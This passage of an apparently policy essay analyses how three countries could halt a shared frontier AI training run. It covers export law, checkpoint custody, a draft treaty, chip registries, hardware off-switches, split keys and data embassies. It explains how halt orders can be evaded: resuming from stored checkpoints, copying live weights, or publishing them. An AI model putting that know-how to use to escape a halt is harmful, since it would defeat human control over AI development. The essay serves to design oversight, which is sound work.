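A sealed copy in B, with no connection to the training chips, could satisfy both orders, since A wants nobody to use the model and B wants to examine it. A could allow this by ordering the developer to freeze any copy that another country had lawfully told it to keep, and to delete the rest. If A insisted on deletion everywhere, the developer would have to break the law in one of the two countries, and would probably obey A, where its managers live.

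### B forbids the export of a copy that C already has

Suppose B decides on day 60 that the model is too dangerous to leave the country and requires a licence to export it. Under data parallelism, the order comes too late for the current version, because C's two groups already have it.

B could argue that its order also applies to copies that left earlier. American export law similarly covers reexports of controlled items, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. Under such a law, B could forbid the holder in C to pass the model on to a fourth country, and punish a holder that disobeyed if it did business in B. But the copy in C may never have been in B. Each site updates its own copy from the shared gradients, so C's own chips produced its version. B would have to base its authority on having contributed 30 percent of the computing, much as the United States once based its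 authority on chips.

The order would have more effect on the future of the run. For the joint training to continue, B must keep sending its gradients, and officials would have to decide whether these count as exports of the model. A gradient isn't a copy of the weights and would be of little use to anyone without them. But C has the current weights, so it needs only the combined gradient to calculate the next version. If the rule covered weights but not gradients, B would in effect export a new version of the model every 20 seconds without a licence.

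If the rule did cover gradients, B would have to leave the run, and A and C would continue without it. B's order would stop B's chips from improving the model further, but it would not confine the model to B.

The order would work much better under pipeline parallelism. C would have only the last fifth of the layers, and B could keep its middle layers from leaving. A complete checkpoint in A would still defeat the order, because the developer could send C the missing layers from there.

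### A halts the run and C lets a local operator continue

In the third conflict, the developer obeys A's halt order and stops every site. C's government then allows the local company that operates the data center to resume training from a checkpoint stored there.

Even if the operator had everything else it needed to restart, the remaining work would take 200 days on 20,000 chips. But it could end the run early, or use the day-60 model immediately. The 2 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 25 H100s, though running the model would take somewhat more memory. A halt order that stopped 100,000 chips would have limited value if a few dozen of them could run the model afterwards.

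A's courts could do little to an operator with no ties to A, but A could order the developer to cancel passwords and to demand that the operator return or delete the checkpoint. The developer could sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. The obvious place to sue would be C's courts, however, and C could pass a law allowing the operator to use the model. The developer might then have a claim for compensation, but that would not stop the training.

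Chip exports could give A or a fourth country more influence. If the United States had supplied the chips and the operator began providing a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, the November rule would require a new licence, even though the chips were already in C. That part of the rule would not apply if the operator worked only for C's own government or companies and C was not embargoed. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule risk import restrictions and tighter controls on future chips.

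The developer could have avoided much of this by storing only encrypted checkpoints in C and keeping the keys elsewhere. The operator would then have needed to save the live weights before the chips shut down. This is another reason for A to have its stop command clear the memory at foreign sites, unless it wants to keep the copies there as evidence.

### Does any rule give the checkpoint to one state?

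In each conflict, both governments had a plausible claim, and the outcome depended on what each could reach. At present, no rule seems to give a checkpoint to one state. Each order governs the copies on the issuing state's territory and the people subject to its power. Encryption keys are a partial exception, because a state that destroys the only key can make a copy useless in a country where it has no authority.

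The US Commerce Department would probably dispute this. Under American export law, a controlled item remains controlled after it leaves the country, and the June letter required a licence for transfers anywhere in the world. On that view, an American order could legally govern a checkpoint in B or C even if no American official could reach it. The argument is reasonable for an American model that left under a licence, but weaker for weights computed abroad on foreign chips, especially now that the government has withdrawn the rule that covered them.

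The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company cut them off too because it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, as Mayer Brown explains. A developer that received an order covering only some copies of a checkpoint might similarly lock them all, including those in countries that wanted to keep theirs.

The host state, B, might object that it has exclusive authority over a copy in its own data center, and that a deletion command sent from A is an unlawful intrusion into a computer in B. Territory is the stronger basis for authority while B's officials are guarding the drives. But B would have difficulty explaining why a company may not delete its own file, unless B had already ordered the company to keep it.

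Owning the checkpoint wouldn't exempt the developer from a valid order to freeze or delete the model, although the developer would argue that governments can only regulate what it does with its property. Ownership would help the developer against an operator that took a copy without permission. The developer could probably protect the weights as a trade secret in most countries, but whether copyright covers them is unsettled.

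Any state would lose most of its power over the model if someone published the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Even the AI Diffusion Rule made an exception for intentional publication, so a developer could have escaped the rule's limits on storing and sending a model by publishing its weights.

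## Can countries agree in advance on how to stop a shared run?

Countries can agree before a run starts who may stop it, which sites must obey and who keeps the copies, but most arrangements for doing this are still proposals. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

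The signatories argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not call for a slowdown now or name a particular tool. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this pressure to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone stopped. Companies sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this year. But in the example, B has little reason to halt its site if it expects C to continue from a copy, so an agreement has to let each country check what the others are doing.

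Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the letter too soft, arguing in part that security measures and oversight would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. thezvi replied that the vague wording let people sign the same request even though they disagree about the danger. MIRI has published a much stricter proposal.

### A limit on the whole run

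*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Models that existed before the treaty could be trained further with at most 10²³ operations.

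The draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, wherever the chips are. Each country promises not to conduct a run above the limit and not to permit one in its jurisdiction. The example run performs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it would reach the limit after 15 hours. C's chips alone would reach it in about three days. The treaty would forbid starting the run.

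If the treaty took effect on day 60, the partly trained model would probably count as an existing one. All 100,000 chips together would use up its remaining training allowance in an hour and a half, and C's chips alone would use it up in seven and a half hours, so a local operator in C could not lawfully finish the training. The operator could still use the model, because the draft restricts training much more than use. But running it would take at least 25 H100s, and the treaty would require that many chips to be in a facility that inspectors can visit.

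That requirement applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the connections between them. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The last phrase would cover the three sites in the example even if they used a low-communication method over slow links, whereas it was doubtful whether California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered them.

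Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve runs in the monitored range in writing at the facility. A central technical body could then ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues treat their thresholds as open to negotiation. If countries raised them enough to allow the example run under monitoring, the body could test a checkpoint on day 60 and order a pause, which A, B and C would each have to enforce at home. One decision would stop all three sites without any country needing authority abroad.

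The veto is the weak point, because the United States and China could each overrule the technical body. If the developer were American, Washington could cancel the pause. Either country could also refuse to approve a rival's run at the outset, to gain time for its own companies. A deadlock at that stage would keep the run from starting, but one on day 60 would leave 100,000 chips running. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests, which makes some kind of veto hard to avoid. Countries could limit the damage by letting a pause take effect at once and ending it only if both countries veto it. The draft includes a related emergency power that lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk.

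Secrecy is another obstacle, since inspectors would see a developer's code and data. The draft provides for supervised, logged access and bans taking storage devices away, though Scher and colleagues accept that some information could leak. The technical body's right to request checkpoints also creates more copies of the model to guard.

States outside the agreement are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that wasn't enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The draft treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and it allows sanctions and, ultimately, action to disrupt a dangerous project. If C refused to join, the chip ban should have kept the developer from putting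 a site there, but the treaty could not remove 20,000 chips that C already had. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it.

A fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in under five years developers could train a model as capable as the example's with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better methods, a step they call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

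### Keeping track of smaller sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading a run over many small sites weakens rules that rely on registering large clusters. The three sites in the example are too big to hide, so the finding matters more after a halt, when someone with a copy of the model might try to continue training at small sites elsewhere.

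Rahman recommends several countermeasures together:

- A registry would record who owns AI chips, and the chips would report where they are.
- Whistleblowers would receive protection and a reward. The model is a US programme for financial crime that pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty.
- Registration would depend on a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed, as it does in Scher and colleagues' definition.
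- Inspectors would visit suspected sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did at each other's nuclear facilities.

Investigators could also look for unexplained chip purchases. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, which would probably miss the training.

These measures work better against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Inspections also need coordination, since some training methods can keep working after losing a site. If officials in A, B and C suspected that a halted run had resumed, they would do best to visit every suspected site at the same time.

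### Controls in the chips

A chip that stopped by itself would make the halt depend less on local officials. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 controls on computing and rates how close each is to working. The table lists some of them and their use in the example.

| Readiness | Controls | Use on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Suspending cloud accounts, metering power, inspecting data centers | Lock out the developer and check that the chips are idle |
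| Near-term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location | Show whether anyone has moved C's chips |
| Needs research | Counters for a chip's operations, off-switches, licences that expire | Stop the chips in all three countries remotely |
| Speculative | Training that several governments must approve with cryptographic keys | Let the governments decide jointly whether the run continues |

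To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up such a network and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million.

An expiring licence would be more powerful. The chip would hold a digital certificate that an authority had to renew regularly, and the chip would stop or slow down without renewal. One design from the research organisation RAND cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its speed. At that speed, the last 40 days of the example run would take almost 11 years.

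Chips with this feature would come too late for a run like the example if it happened today. Ansari cites estimates that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that enough data centers would have them only after another 4 years. Someone would also have to test the controls against owners who can take the chips apart. Ansari's main conclusion is that the controls an international treaty needs most are the least mature, and that governments should fund the research before passing laws that assume it has succeeded.

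Even a working switch would meet political resistance. If the United States controlled the licences, it could turn off data centers in countries B and C for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept that. The usual proposed solution is to share control of the switch among several governments. Monitoring could also expose trade secrets and customers' private data.

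### Dividing the keys or the weights

Ansari describes three proposals for shared control. Sastry and colleagues suggest letting training start only when every required party has signed with its own cryptographic key. Haydn Belfield proposes the same for large runs, and Petrie and colleagues would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. Ansari compares the idea to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designs don't specify who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one didn't answer.

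The number of required signatures decides who can stop the run. If $k$ of $n$ governments must sign for training to continue, then it takes

$$n - k + 1$$

refusals to stop it. Suppose that the chips in the example need a new licence every day, and that each government independently misses 1 percent of its signatures because of a technical fault or a delay.

| Signatures needed out of three | Refusals that stop the run | Expected accidental stops in 100 days |
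|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

C can stop the other two countries' chips only if the run needs signatures from all three. That rule also gives C the most power to blackmail the others, since it could demand a larger share of the model in return for signing. If two signatures are enough, no country can block the run alone, but C can't stop a run that A and B want to continue.

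The countries could instead use pipeline parallelism to divide the model's layers among them, so that any country could stop the run and none could continue it alone. This needs no new chips, although training between distant sites might be slower. The developer would also have to store each part of a checkpoint only in the country that held those layers, because a complete copy in A would allow training to continue there without the others.

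Dividing the key to an encrypted checkpoint is easier than dividing control of the chips. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into three shares so that any two are enough to rebuild it. But splitting the key doesn't protect the live weights. Some newer chips can shield data from the machine's owner, but Ansari reports that this protection doesn't yet extend to jobs on many GPUs. So in a data-parallel run, each country could still take a full copy of the weights from its own site.

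Scher and colleagues list a joint international AI project among the alternatives to their treaty. They reject it for now because no international body knows how to make advanced AI safe either. But they suggest that a globally monitored project might be one condition for eventually lifting the ban. If such a project trained a model in several countries, splitting the model's weights among them would at least prevent a member from leaving with a working model.

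### One state's law in another state's data center

Two countries can also agree to set up a data embassy, a data center in one country where the other's law applies. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, under which Estonia keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg with protection similar to an embassy's. The arrangement serves a state's own data and systems, so it would probably not cover an order to a commercial developer. If a government trained its own model in a data embassy, the protection might prevent the host country from entering to stop the run.

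Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader version that includes companies. Its technology regulator, CST (2025), asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A hub could be a whole data center or a separate part of one, and there would be three kinds:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's sole use, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* explains.
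- An extended hub would let an approved operator serve itself or other customers under the foreign country's laws, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).
- In a virtual hub, a local company would run the data center, but a foreign country would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customers' content, according to Pinsent Masons.

Law firms' summaries of the draft cover data and services but don't mention halt orders, so whether the draft applies to them is a matter of interpretation. If C passed the same law and the developer's site there became an extended hub under A's law, A's order to stop training would probably bind the operator in C much as it would in A. Al Tamimi & Company (2025) notes that the foreign country must also make sure its operators comply.

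A virtual hub would give A less power. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* describes the foreign state's enforcement powers as applying to "customer content". A checkpoint seems to fit that description, so A could probably order the local company to freeze it. Whether the term also covers the computing itself is less clear.

C would give up some of its own power to halt the site. It could end the arrangement to protect national interests, but the draft gives 120 days as an example of a transition period for virtual hubs, and on day 60 the run has only 40 days left. To stop the training in time, C would have to use local authorities' power to intervene in emergencies, which Al Tamimi & Company describe. C and A might well disagree about whether a dangerous model in training is an emergency, so their agreement should state that it is. B would also need its own agreement with A, or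 A's order would still have no force in B.

### Terms for a shared run

The developer and the three governments could write the rules into the licences, investment agreements and contracts that create the sites. Governments can already attach conditions to chip exports. The table separates existing or drafted rules from terms only suggested for a run like the example.

| Term | Exists or has a draft | Only suggested |
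|---|---|---|
| Lead state | A foreign country's law in a hub, in Saudi Arabia's draft | One named state decides for every site |
| Duty to stop all sites | Pause orders in Scher and colleagues' draft; the developer's duty in the vetoed SB 1047 | Operators in B and C must obey a notice from A |
| Custody of checkpoints | Foreign jurisdiction over customer content in Saudi Arabia's draft; withdrawn US rules on storing weights | One sealed checkpoint with a divided key |
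| Rehearsed stops | Pauses that companies chose themselves | Regular tests at every site, with officials present |

A is the obvious lead state because it hosts the developer, the coordinator and half the chips. But if A alone could stop the run, B and C would depend on A's judgement, which they might trust less than their own. A compromise would let any of the three stop every site for 14 days, while a longer stop would need two of them to agree.

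Stopping first would avoid the delay of seeking consent, since the run would complete another 30,000 steps during a week of negotiations. A false alarm would have a limited cost, about $67 million for 14 idle days on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. To discourage countries from using stops to extract concessions, the agreement could allow each country only one stop per run. It could also make the country pay if independent experts found no reasonable grounds for the stop. A poor country might then hesitate to report a real danger, so the payment should probably be well below the full cost.

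If A and B voted to continue after the 14 days, C could still withdraw its own chips, which would delay the run by 10 days. The agreement would have given C a chance to persuade the others while the run was paused, but not a permanent veto.

The developer's signature wouldn't be enough to enforce any of this. The data center operators and cloud companies would have to accept the same duties, and B and C would need laws that made the notice binding on their territory. Otherwise a breach might lead only to a claim for damages after the model was finished. The duties should also cover restarting the run.

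For the checkpoints, the developer could save one final copy, encrypt it, store it in all three countries and delete the rest. The decryption key could be split into three shares, one per country. If any two shares could rebuild the key, no country could use or destroy the model alone, but B and C could still finish the run together without A. Requiring all three shares would prevent that, but then any country could make the model permanently unusable by destroying its share. Neither arrangement rules out a hidden copy, so the custody terms also need inspections.

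A rehearsal that stopped all 100,000 chips for an hour would cost about $200,000, a small fraction of the $480 million spent on computing for the run. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September shows why rehearsals are needed. The operators in B and C should practise stopping without help from the coordinator, and the test should confirm that no site rejoins the run by itself.

Developers may object that foreign officials would learn secrets during these tests. But officials wouldn't need to see the code or the weights to confirm a complete stop, because a power meter can show that a whole site has gone idle. A developer that wanted to use the chips for other work during a halt would have to give inspectors more access.
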